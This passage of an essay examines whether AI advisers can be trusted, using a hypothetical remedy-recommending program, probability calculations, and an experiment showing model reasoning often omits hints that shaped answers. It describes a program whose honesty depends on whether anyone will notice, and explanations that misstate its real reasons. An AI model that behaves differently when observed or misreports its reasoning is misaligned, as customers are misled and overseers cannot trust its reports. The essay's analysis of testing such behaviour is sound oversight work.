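AI developers also scan models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and the experiment suggests how much they can learn from it. Suppose there is an even chance that a hint influenced an answer. If the reasoning mentions an influential hint 25% of the time and never falsely claims that a hint was influential, then finding no mention lowers the probability from 0.5 to only

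0.5 × 0.75 ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43.

An admission would be strong evidence that the hint mattered, but silence is weak evidence that it didn't.

Some writers call these omissions confabulation. The comparison is useful, but a person who confabulates is sincere, and it is unclear whether a language model can be sincere or insincere. Without settling this, a customer can still ask whether the stated reasons predict what the model will do next. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, those predictions would often have been wrong, because anyone who believed the reasoning would have expected the same answer without the hint.

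### Goals without goodwill

Suppose the program on the granddaughter's website was trained by its supplier to increase profits. It has a goal in the same limited sense as the holiday-booking program. It doesn't wish customers well or ill, and a customer's dependence on its advice affects its recommendations only if that dependence affects profits. It therefore isn't trustworthy on Baier's account or Jones's. The prudent merchant wasn't trustworthy on those accounts either, but his customers could still ask how he would behave when honesty was no longer profitable.

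An inspector can test the program's steadiness more directly than the merchant's. She could ask it about the same two remedies thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. She might raise the profit on the expensive remedy, or mention that the customer's sister is a nurse who will check the purchase. Suppose the program recommends the cheaper remedy 98% of the time when there is a nurse in the family and 83% of the time when there isn't. Its honesty then depends partly on whether anyone is likely to notice, as the merchant's did. Steadiness is the part of the steady-motive reading that concerns behaviour, so the inspector can test it without deciding whether the program has motives.

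She can also put a rough limit on how often the program gives bad advice. If it misled customers 0.3% of the time, she would have about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no bad advice in 1,000 independent trials. Seeing none would therefore suggest that the true rate is lower, but a shop with 50,000 customers a year might still mislead up to 150 of them.

The test is useful only to the extent that it resembles real sales. The newcomer learned nothing from the fair price the merchant charged a traveller he took for an inspector. Likewise, if the test questions are all neatly typed but real customers make spelling mistakes, the program might give one kind of advice in tests and another in the shop, even if nobody intended it.

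The inspector can test the program's explanations too, using Chen and colleagues' method. If the explanation for recommending the expensive remedy is that it is gentler on the stomach, she can make the two remedies equally gentle and see whether the recommendation changes. If it changes only when she makes them equally profitable, the explanation was inaccurate.

No such test would reveal goodwill, because a program trained to please customers might give the same answers as one that cared about them, if a program could care at all. A customer can still apply the no-wrong reading to the people who run the shop. She could hardly object to the granddaughter wanting to make a living, but she could fairly object if the granddaughter called the program an impartial adviser while knowing that it favoured whatever earned her most.

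The customer also has to depend on the granddaughter to tell her if the program changes. Its supplier might replace it overnight with a new version that has the same name and the same friendly manner. The inspector's thousand trials would then be evidence about a program that nobody was using any more.
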